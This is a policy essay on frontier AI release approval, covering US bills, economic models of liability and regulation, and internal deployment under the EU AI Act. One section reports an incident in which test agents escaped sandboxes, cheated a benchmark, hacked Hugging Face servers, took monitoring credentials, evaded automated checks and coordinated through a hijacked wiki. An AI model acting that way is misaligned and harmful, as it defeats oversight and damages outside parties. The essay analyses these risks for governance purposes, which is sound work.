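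Anthropic has changed its position several times. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to require developers to disclose their testing methods and publish plans to reduce risks before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In June 2026 he proposed an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models. Such an agency could act on its own authority, which the October draft would not allow.

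thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* argues that Anthropic is more worried about the government using rules against Anthropic than about the government's ability to enforce them against everyone. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER, especially in the government's power to write rules and order emergency shutdowns. He adds in Anthropic's defence that a hostile president could abuse these powers most easily. Anthropic's experience in June gives it good grounds to fear such abuse, but the safeguard would also protect a reckless developer while the Commerce Department prepares its case.

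Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in July that an industry-funded body should test frontier models under government oversight. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. A board with a majority of independent members would oversee tests for cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States, according to TechCentral. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

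The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within a day, though it is more demanding than their response suggests. It would begin much like the present voluntary system but end by requiring approval before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute also wants developers to pay, so industry funding is not necessarily a problem. It would be one if developers could cut the budget after an unwelcome decision.

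OpenAI wants testing by CAISI to be mandatory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework of this kind and finds two gaps: CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could launch if CAISI missed its deadline. The thoroughness of the testing would therefore depend on how much time CAISI's staff had. Mandatory testing would still prevent a developer from withholding a model from testers, as Google DeepMind reportedly did with AISI in 2025, but the developer could release the model even if the results were bad.

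| Design | Who tests | Time limits | Reason for holding a model back | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Release waits for approval | No approval yet | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Tests before internal or external deployment | Model misses federal standards or seems unacceptably dangerous | Secretary of Commerce |
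| American AI Security Act | NSA | 30 days plus 30, then release allowed | Developer has not carried out the NSA's recommendations | NSA recommends, under Commerce Department rules |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Licensed private verifiers | No wait before release; orders last 45 days, then 90 | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce, with a hearing and then court review |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered private evaluators | No wait before release | Foreseeable, imminent risk of a listed kind | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
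| Hassabis's plan | Industry-funded body | Up to 30 days, voluntary at first | Model fails the tests, once they are compulsory | The standards body |
| Mandatory CAISI testing | CAISI | Deadline, then release allowed | None | Developer |

### One model under three designs

Suppose a developer wants to launch a model on 1 March 2027. In testing, the model broke into a simulated company network in 3 of 20 attempts. Nobody was defending that network, and experts disagree about whether the same attack would work on a real electricity company. If it did, the damage could exceed $1 billion.

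Under the American AI Security Act, if the developer gave the model to the NSA on 1 January, the NSA would have until 31 January, or until 2 March with an extension. It could recommend a precaution, such as identity checks for customers who want to use the model for security work, without settling the argument about real networks. If its experts were still arguing on 2 March, the developer could launch without changing anything.

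Under MONITOR, the same doubt would count against the developer. It could not launch the model on 1 March without approval, so it would have a strong reason to build a defended network and repeat the test, or to propose a release to a few vetted customers. If the model failed to break into the defended network, the regulator could approve it with more confidence. But the developer would also have to wait if the regulator was too busy to read the results.

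Under FRONTIER, the model would go out on 1 March unless somebody intervened. The verifier would have to decide in February whether three successes against an undefended network amounted to an imminent catastrophic risk. If it thought so, it would tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary might issue a provisional order on 25 February that kept the model from the public but let electricity companies use it to check their own systems. That order would expire by 11 April at the latest. The Secretary could not issue another on the same facts, so the government would have about six weeks to find out whether the attack worked on a defended network. (Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to convince a judge first, which would be difficult with only this test.)

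If this model runs on the developer's computers, FRONTIER probably gives the best result, because the order would allow time for the missing experiment and then lapse unless the evidence became stronger. That result depends on a verifier or an official recognising the danger in February. If the developer planned to publish the parameters on 1 March and nobody acted in time, no later order could undo the publication, and MONITOR would have been the safer law.

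### Where the bills stand

None of these bills has become law. FRONTIER has been in two House committees since its introduction on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought the wider package it came from might be ready for a floor vote in December. By early December his Democratic partner, Lori Trahan, had revised the bill, but Obernolte had not formally joined the new version. Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November, which also went to two House committees. Schiff has introduced MONITOR in the Senate. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, backed by one Republican, Celeste Maloy, and two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs.

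Bills not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The new Congress will have Democratic majorities, and Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on frontier models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would go much further than testing by pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

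In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill. As of September, it would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and allowed the government to block unsafe models, with a right to challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026) writes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests.

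That bill would also have overridden state AI laws, a provision that has divided supporters of federal regulation. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft that became FRONTIER the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so much state law. The July version of FRONTIER still overrode state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. By December, MONITOR, the SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER all left stronger state laws in place.

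A bill would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. His June order ruled out licensing, and Sriram Krishnan, the senior White House adviser on AI until the end of that month, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI". An emergency power probably has a better chance of becoming law than MONITOR, since the administration has already claimed a similar power under export law.

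### Authorisation in the European Union

In Britain, the Commons committee's proposal would give a regulator the power to block models. The think tank Pour Demain wants the EU to go further and authorise general-purpose models with systemic risk before they enter the market. Farrell draws a comparison with medicines and aircraft, which already need approval under European law, so such a requirement would have a precedent.

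The developer's Model Report could then become an application for approval. The Commission, rather than the company, would decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and the developer would have to wait for that decision before releasing the model. This would probably require a change to the AI Act, because the Commission can currently investigate and restrict a model but cannot require every developer to seek approval first.

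The AI Office would also need more people, because it could no longer choose which models to examine. Developers would still need authorisation only before market entry, so one that offered a model just to selected companies in the United States might never have to apply.

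## The case against holding releases, and what delay costs

Requiring approval for every frontier model delays the harmless ones too, because officials can't tell which are harmless until they have examined them. Many American opponents of approval accept that the dangers are real, but they object to the harm done by delay and to who would decide when a model can be released.

### What people lose while a model waits

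Developers often replace their models within months, and government reviews can take far longer. *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (Castro, 2026) notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft. Even short reviews could create a queue. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, expresses doubt that CAISI has the staff for all the models that might arrive within 90 days, and cites a recent three-month period with six releases. Another Lawfare article adds that the loss from delay compounds, because new ideas build on earlier ones.

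Nobody in Congress has proposed a five-year review, though, and the American AI Security Act would cap reviews at 60 days. A programmer who waits a month for a better model also still has the old one, and so loses only the improvement for that month. That loss is small for a minor update and large for a model that can do something new, which is also the kind of model officials most want to examine.

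The objection that delay holds back defensive uses is harder to answer. A hospital can use a strong model to find security holes in its own software, and until it does, attackers with older tools can still exploit them. Castro argues that insecure code and unpatched systems were a problem long before frontier AI. Stout, a scholar quoted in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, thinks security will depend on spreading useful capability widely, "not concentrating it in a few government-blessed intermediaries".

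Restricted release is the best reply to the concern that delay hurts defenders, because a state can keep a model from the public and still let defenders use it. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a group of organisations and had added another 150 by early June, according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*. A head start can help defenders because an attacker can exploit a newly found flaw at once, while a hospital needs time to install the fix.

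But somebody has to choose the defenders, and a small clinic is unlikely to be among the first chosen. Just Security warns that under the June order "trusted partners" could keep their privileged access indefinitely. In remarks reproduced by the advocacy group Encode, Helen Toner, the interim head of CSET, says that barriers to release lengthen the time in which companies have advanced models that the public and independent experts cannot examine.

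### Whom approval would favour

An approval process costs a large company proportionally less than a small one. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, is not surprised that OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023. He doesn't question Altman's sincerity but thinks licences would keep start-ups out and push the remaining firms to standardise their products. According to Mondaq, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said in September that AI companies could appear to be "moat digging" if they lobby for new rules while seeking exemptions from competition law.

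Careful drafting can answer much of this objection. FRONTIER applies its heaviest duties only to companies with billions in revenue and AI spending, and Hassabis would exempt start-ups. An exempt company could in principle build a dangerous model. But a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford a review of it, unless the review is so slow that the company runs out of money while waiting.

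A deeper, political objection is that officials who can hold a model back can do so for reasons unrelated to safety. Castro asks readers to imagine Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War if the government could also have stopped all the company's commercial releases. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, fears an administration "holding frontier models hostage for political concessions". Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, told CBN that the June order gives the NSA director so much discretion over which models to examine that the government could "weaponize" it against companies it is clashing with. Even Senator Mark Warner, who wants compulsory testing, said he would watch for attempts to use the programme to force changes in companies' products, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

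These critics can point to the events of June and July. Fable 5 was shut down, and, according to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 from 26 June until the government cleared it on 8 July. Londoño (2026) complains in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that no outsider knows what made these models too dangerous to release or what later made them safe enough.

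In the same article he considers an FDA-style process deeply flawed and open to political abuse, but he thinks the June system is worse, partly because it lacks oversight by Congress. That concession weakens the general case against approval, because it means his strongest evidence counts against discretion without rules. Anthropic had no licensing law to obey in June, but that didn't protect it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had first tried and failed to persuade the company to pause the release.

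A statute would make it harder to punish a company using a safety review as a pretext, though a hostile official could still read slowly or ask for one more test.

Opponents have sometimes used Britain as a warning. After the New York Times reported in May that Britain was developing a review of this kind, a staff member of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, attacked "UK-style pre-approval" as a giant step backwards. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, thezvi corrected the report, pointing out that British testing is voluntary.

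### Free speech and prior restraint

American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraint", in which the government forbids speech in advance instead of punishing unlawful speech afterwards. Castro thinks that AI models are more like software, publishing or speech than like drugs, and that the same suspicion should apply to them.

*Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) rests the legal case on two doctrines. Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, including a machine. The Supreme Court also confirmed in *Moody v. NetChoice* that companies have a right to editorial control, and Barthold applies that right to a developer's choice of training data, aims and guardrails.

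The most useful reply comes from Mark and Scher (2025), who favour restricting dangerous models and examine in *Governing AI R&D* which restrictions would survive in court. They expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, and the text that people produce with a model, but not the model's parameters, which instruct a machine and convey no ideas from one person to another. They rely partly on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program without an export licence. A court treated his source code as speech because he used it to communicate with other researchers. The case never reached the Supreme Court, which hadn't ruled on software or on the output of language models when Mark and Scher wrote.

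Even if a model counts as speech, the type of restraint matters. An outright ban on publication is a "classic" prior restraint, which courts almost never allow. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War because it could not show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a judge did stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar material. Mark and Scher think a law that classified AI research as secret would face the Pentagon Papers test.

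They put release approval in a milder category, the administrative prior restraint, which covers licensing schemes. Courts may accept such a scheme if it has four safeguards:

- clear standards for approval and refusal;
- a prompt decision;
- review by a court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

A court would also ask whether the rule targets what a model says. If so, the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; otherwise, an important interest and a looser fit are enough. Safety tests will be hard to classify. A test of whether a model can break into a network looks like a test of conduct, but a test of whether it explains how to make a pathogen depends on the words in the answer. Mark and Scher see some support for such rules in a 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even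 in peaceful methods, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. They think judges would accept a comparable argument about biological weapons more readily than one about AI escaping human control.

The designs in Congress differ in how well they meet the four safeguards. FRONTIER looks fairly strong because it requires evidence and a hearing, and a developer could take constitutional claims, including free-speech claims, to court at once. MONITOR would be more open to legal challenge if it made the developer prove that its model is safe and set no deadline for an answer. The June directive against Anthropic had no published standard. The First Amendment therefore seems to restrict how a government may hold a release more than whether it may do so.

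### The race with China

President Trump told reporters he postponed the May version of his order because the United States was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. He later said the draft "could've been a blocker", according to the Hoover Institution. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises him, had lobbied against the draft. Castro similarly argues that American firms would bear the burden while foreign developers kept releasing models, including open-weight ones that Americans can download.

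A hold on release doesn't stop research, however. During the 30 days, the developer can still use the model internally and train the next one. It loses customers and revenue, which pay for later research, but the hold doesn't delay its engineers' work by a full month. Release can even help a foreign competitor, which may train its own model on the released model's answers.

Sacks seems to think the effect of a review depends on its schedule. CyberScoop reports that he called the cut from 90 days to 30 "a game changer" because developers could take part without delaying their releases. If he is right, a review that fits into the time before a planned launch reduces the lead only slightly. A review that starts when the developer is ready to launch reduces it more, and a hold with no end date would reduce it further still.

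### The complaint that review reassures without protecting

Other critics think the voluntary system does too little. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that reviewing a model "without consequence does not equate with meaningful oversight". She also objects that AI companies would help design the review and that most people able to do it work for those companies. She wants independent institutes with their own computers and stable funding to test models before and after release and publish the results.

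Lyons argues that a government certificate offers "at most a false sense of security", because even developers with full access to their own models cannot predict or eliminate all their failures. In the Cato Institute's *Cato's Londoño* (2026), Londoño asks whether victims could still sue if a developer made a false safety claim, got the government's approval and then caused damage. The question concerns the August framework, under which the government keeps the tests and their results secret.

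Legislators could answer him with one sentence stating that clearance is no defence in court. Lyons's point is weaker than it sounds, because a test that finds some flaws is useful even if it can't prove that no others exist. Hatheway's objection is the most serious for Britain and the United States, where a bad test result doesn't oblige anyone to act. Voluntary review still lets developers fix flaws and lets officials warn hospitals and banks, but people who hear that the government tested a model may assume it could have blocked the model's release.

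### Rules before harm or liability after it

Most opponents of pre-release approval would rather let people sue. Lyons thinks lawsuits would show, case by case, which capabilities cause real injuries, and that industry standards would develop from the results. He also notes that Anthropic held back Mythos Preview without a government order.

Economists have studied this choice for decades. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four things that decide whether a society should rely on liability or on safety rules. Frontier models give a mixed answer:

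- **Knowledge of the risk.** If companies understand it better than officials do, liability works well, since each company can choose its own precautions. Developers know their models best, but intelligence agencies may know more about the attackers.
- **Ability to pay.** A company that can lose no more than it owns has too little reason to prevent a larger loss. A later survey by Shavell calls this the "judgment-proof problem". Even a rich developer might be unable to pay for a catastrophe.
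- **The chance of escaping a lawsuit.** Victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used.
- **Administrative costs.** Courts deal only with accidents that have happened, whereas an approval office has to examine every model the law covers.

The second and third points favour rules before release, at least for the largest harms, while the fourth favours liability. A companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), finds that neither is always better and that using both is generally an advantage, because regulators lack perfect information and lawsuits don't reach everyone who causes harm.

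Liability can slow innovation too. Gans (2024) cites research by Galasso and Luo in which patenting on medical implants fell 35 percent after it became possible that product liability would be extended. A country that relies on lawsuits instead of approval may therefore still lose some products in exchange for safety, though the loss would be less visible than under approval.

Newer models deal with AI directly. In the one by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a developer can release a product to everyone at once or first to a limited group of users, from whom everybody learns how harmful it is. Each user gains something, but each additional user also imposes a small expected cost on every household in the country. Society should want a full release only if

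*benefit per user ≥ (number of households + developer's own exposure) × expected cost to each household.*

The developer doesn't consider how many households bear the costs of its product. In an invented example, a country has 100 million households, and each extra user gains $100 but costs every household two millionths of a dollar. Those costs add up to $200 per extra user, so the release does more harm than good. The developer still releases the product because it bears almost none of those costs.

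The standard remedy is to charge the developer for the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues find that charging for actual damage afterwards works perfectly if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. It fails if the developer is more optimistic than the regulator, because the developer then underestimates what it will have to pay. A charge in advance could correct for this optimism, but the regulator would have to know what the developer really believes, and the developer would gain by pretending to be more pessimistic than it is. A cap on liability further weakens charges made afterwards.

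In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a limit on quantity works. The regulator allows a full release if uncertainty is low. If it is high, the regulator restricts the product to a test group, reads the results, and then approves a wider release or orders a withdrawal. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as the kind of limited rollout they had in mind. If nobody can reverse a release, the test group loses its purpose, and the regulator must allow or forbid the product based on what it already knows.

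The result is good support for staged approval, but it depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The model has one developer with no competitors, measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs, and gives the regulator no political motives. Londoño would reject the assumption about motives. The recommendation has also changed since the first version, by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), which found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough on its own, but that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome if tests were cheap.

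Whether waiting helps depends on how society learns about the risks. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume that this knowledge arrives with time, and find that adoption should be gradual. In the published version, they find that a technology that improves faster should even spread more slowly if its potential damage is large and grows with its productivity. Gans assumes that people learn about harm by using the technology, which can justify faster adoption if they can reverse it. Each assumption holds for part of the problem. Testers can discover in a laboratory that a model writes working attack code, but only use will show how millions of people come to depend on it.

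### The two errors of a gatekeeper

An office that approves products can let a dangerous one through or hold back a safe one. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) describes the same two errors for AI rules, which can admit providers that don't comply and exclude those that do. With a given test, an office can reduce one error only by committing more of the other, and reducing both requires a better test. For example, if the office blocks every model that breaks into a simulated network even once in 20 attempts, it will catch more dangerous models than if it blocks only those that succeed at least ten times, but it will also stop more harmless ones. *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical study of private regulators that governments pay, finds that deterring unsafe companies often also slows companies whose products carry little risk, but that well-designed incentives can reduce this side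 effect without much extra danger.

The harm from approving a dangerous product is also easier to see than the harm from delaying a useful one. If a regulator approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified and Congress holds hearings. A patient who dies while a useful drug awaits approval rarely knows that it existed. Officials therefore have a reason to be too cautious. AI developers partly offset this incentive, since a company with a finished model and a launch date complains loudly about delay.

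Medicines offer the longest record of both errors, holding back good products and releasing harmful ones. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) asserts that waiting for approval has held back promising medicines and would do the same to AI. Serious research supports the claim about medicines. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year fell by more than half after the 1962 drug law, and that patients lost more than they gained from it. Other economists blamed the law for only part of the fall, because new drugs also became rarer in Britain. But delay also protected patients when Frances Kelsey held up approval of thalidomide and kept it off the American market.

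Later experience suggests that more funding can speed up reviews. From 1992 the FDA charged companies fees, hired more reviewers and accepted target dates, and typical reviews became much shorter. But Daniel Carpenter, the FDA historian, and his colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems afterwards than other drugs. The American AI Security Act could create a similar problem, because it lets a developer launch if a deadline is missed. None of this evidence gives a figure for the harm from delaying an AI model. Such delays last weeks instead of years, and people can usually use an older model in the meantime.

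### A worked example

The conflict between the two errors is easier to judge with numbers. All the numbers here are invented. A review is worth having if

*chance of a grave flaw × chance the review finds it × harm avoided > benefit lost to the review and to false alarms.*

A hypothetical model has a 1 percent chance of a flaw that would cause $50 billion of harm. If the flaw exists, a review has a 50 percent chance of finding it. If the review finds it, officials prevent the harm. On average, the review averts $250 million of harm (0.01 × 0.5 × $50 billion).

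Suppose people would gain $5 million a day from the model. A 30-day hold costs them $150 million. The review also wrongly flags 10 percent of sound models and holds each for another 90 days, which adds 0.99 × 0.1 × 90 × $5 million, or about $45 million. The total cost is about $195 million, so the review's benefits exceed its cost by roughly $55 million.

Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how good the test is and, even more, on when the review takes place. A test certain to find the flaw would avert $500 million in losses on average, so a review that costs $195 million breaks even if it finds about 39 percent of grave flaws. Developers usually spend weeks on their own tests before launch, and officials could do their review during the same weeks.

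| When the review happens | Cost of the hold | Cost of false alarms | Detection needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the developer's own tests | $150m | $45m | 39% |
| 20 of the 30 days during those tests | $50m | $45m | 19% |
| Entirely during those tests | $0 | $45m | 9% |

Running the review alongside the developer's tests thus improves the result more than making the test itself much better would. However, officials may examine a version that the developer later changes.

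Other assumptions can reverse the result. If the chance of a grave flaw is 0.5 percent, a review after the developer's tests must find about 78 percent of flaws to break even. If the model is worth $20 million a day, the hold and the false alarms cost about $778 million, and even a perfect test wouldn't justify them. A parallel review would still be worthwhile in that case if it found at least 36 percent of flaws.

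This calculation leaves out a lot. The 50 percent should count only flaws that the developer would have missed, and finding a flaw helps only if somebody acts on it, which the developer may not do in a voluntary system. The $5 million a day should measure how much more the country gains from the new model than from the old one. It should exclude sales that go to a competitor, since losing those sales costs the developer money but may cost the public nothing. The harm may also be smaller if the developer can switch the model off, and customers may get a similar foreign model during the hold anyway.

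Some of the missing costs can't be measured per day of delay. Investors may avoid companies that depend on an official's goodwill, and a developer with a government certificate may become careless. However, many people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a small chance of a catastrophe, which favors holding releases.

### The data that would settle it

Governments and companies already hold much of the evidence needed to replace the invented numbers. For each review, CAISI and AISI could publish how long it took, how long it delayed the launch, which serious flaws the reviewers found that the developer had missed, and what the developer changed, leaving out technical details that would help an attacker. Later incidents would show what the reviewers missed, and retesting models they had held back would show some of the false alarms.

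Researchers could measure the harm from delay by studying the interruptions to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June and July. Usage records could show how many customers moved to another model, how many went back to an older one and how much less work they finished. Security companies could report how many vulnerabilities they would normally have repaired in that time.

The probability of a grave flaw will be the hardest number to estimate, because frontier models are few and catastrophes are rare. Data on near misses would help if developers had to report them in a common format. Insurance premiums might also help, but Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from corporate policies, which suggests that they can't price the risk either.

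A government could also design its rule so that it learns from the results. Lawfare complains that policy "experiments" often lack a testable hypothesis and then stay in force permanently. Congress could have reviews of comparable models start at different times before launch, have the delays and findings published, and let the law expire after three years unless the results justified renewing it.

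## Whether the danger begins before a model is released

In January 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. It argues that a powerful model can endanger people who have never used it, even while it is still inside the company. Cars and toys, by contrast, mainly endanger the people who buy them, so testing before release suits them. METR's argument challenges the assumption, made in the argument over delay, that a model is harmless while it waits for release.

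METR lists three ways a model could cause harm before it is released. Thieves could steal the model and use it for harm. Employees could misuse it without anyone outside the company knowing. The model could pursue goals that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's computers, and this could begin during training. A test shortly before release comes too late for all three.

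METR also thinks that training a model is harder to reverse than using or releasing it. A company can stop using a model, but the trained model still exists as a file that somebody could steal. (Releasing an open-weight model is just as hard to reverse.)

METR considered tests before release probably necessary, but it also wanted companies to forecast what their next models would be able to do, test for dangerous abilities at least before widespread internal use, and improve their security and monitoring. It wanted them to disclose how they make these decisions, even for models they never release.

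### What happened next

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. It also cites METR's finding from early 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

That finding comes from a pilot study, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR assessed the agents working inside these companies, meaning models that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge. METR was judging what the agents could have done, but four months later agents at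 OpenAI did something similar.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out of their isolated environments, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1 drove most of this. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) described it as an internal research prototype that was "never intended for public release".

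The trouble began in training, when an agent left a note on 12 May asking other agents for a missing file, although they were supposed to work separately. By late May, agents had reached the open internet, and an internal team noticed. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the security team repaired the affected system and the tests resumed. The leaders of that response did not know the significance of what the internal team had seen in May.

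In the main test, ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Agents looked for solutions on other companies' systems instead of giving up. Most of them already had the answer by cheating, but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. They broke into Hugging Face, which did not raise their scores.

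The Next Web reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its products or its customers' data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents.

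OpenAI brought in two safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Three researchers spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts their introduction. They found that the agents evaded automated security checks but made less effort to avoid humans. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore rests mostly on OpenAI's word, though the company had little reason to invent details that embarrass it.

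Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had also got into other organisations' systems during tests, so more than one company has had this problem.

The July break-in is good evidence for METR's third danger, a model that pursues goals nobody gave it. It is not evidence of theft or misuse by staff, because OpenAI found that no human directed the agents. The known damage was limited compared with the catastrophes that most release-approval proposals are meant to prevent.

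It also suggests that the same model can be more dangerous inside a company than outside. OpenAI had not applied all the safeguards of its public products to these tests. It later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the instructions and software around public ChatGPT could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had not run its system for monitoring models' written reasoning on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

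A government review of releases would probably have missed the model that did most of the damage, because it had no release date to prompt a review. Agents running this unreleased model regained access to the internet on 8 July, the same day the US government cleared GPT-5.6 for wider release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol later took part in the incident and copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset.

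### Which rules applied in July

The Next Web concludes that the EU AI Act's duties to report serious incidents and protect a model apply only once the model has been placed on the market, which would exclude the main model in this case. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI would have had to report that model's part in any serious incident. But the AI Office could not enforce either duty until August.

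OpenAI filed a report with the European Commission about an earlier incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed the filing but would not say when it arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The filing does not prove that the Act covers unreleased models, since a company may report an incident out of caution and the agents may have been running a model already on sale.

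The American order of June does not help with a model like this, because the government's access period depends on a planned release. California's SB 53 was in force and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, including those that involve internal use. OpenAI owed California a report only if the break-in met the statute's definition of such an incident. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and some weeks later Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena. No British law on frontier models applied, and the Commons committee did not propose controls on internal deployment until November.

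### Whether the AI Act covers internal deployment

Andrš raises this question because of the July incident, in which OpenAI found that the internal-only model "had the broadest confirmed role". Andrš considers the question especially important if AI systems begin to create new versions of themselves without human help, since a company would often use such systems internally.

Pistillo examines the text article by article. He considers the question open, but thinks that the Act could cover most internal deployment.

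His argument depends on the difference between a model and a system. A system is one or more models combined with the software, tools and permissions that make them useful. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them "into service". For general-purpose models, the same article mentions only placing on the market. A company that uses its own unreleased model therefore seems at first to be outside the Act.

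But companies rarely use a bare model. Consider an American developer that builds an unreleased model into a coding assistant and gives it to its engineers in Dublin. Pistillo would reason as follows:

1. The coding assistant is an AI system. Article 3(11) defines putting a system into service to include supplying it "for own use in the Union", so the developer has put the assistant into service.
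2. Recital 97 states that when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".
3. The developer therefore has the duties that come with placing a model on the market, even though no customer has ever used it.

The Act might apply even if the developer keeps the assistant in California, because Article 2(1)(c) covers systems outside the EU if people use their output in the EU. For example, it could arguably apply if the Dublin office relied on a research report that the assistant wrote in San Francisco.

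Pistillo also considers a more direct argument that a developer could place a model on the market by supplying it to itself. The Act defines market entry as supply "in the course of a commercial activity", and the EU's deforestation regulation uses the same phrase for goods that a trader uses in its own business. He admits that this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of the words and nearly erases the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

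#### The objections

The developer has a good reply, because Recital 97 also states that the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes". These processes must not be essential for providing a product or service to others, and they must not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this passage only in a footnote, although it is the most direct exception to his argument.

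A model that drafts minutes for the legal department would probably meet both conditions. A model that writes most of the code for the developer's next product probably would not, because the developer would struggle to argue that this work was inessential to the product. A model that does research for a product three years away falls between the two. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines give some support for covering internally used models, since they list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market.

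The second objection is that a recital cannot override an article. Article 2(1)(a) mentions putting into service for systems but not for models, and a court could conclude that the omission was deliberate. Pistillo himself rejects a different recital because it conflicts with an article. He replies that excluding these models would have an odd result, because the Act would cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable general-purpose ones.

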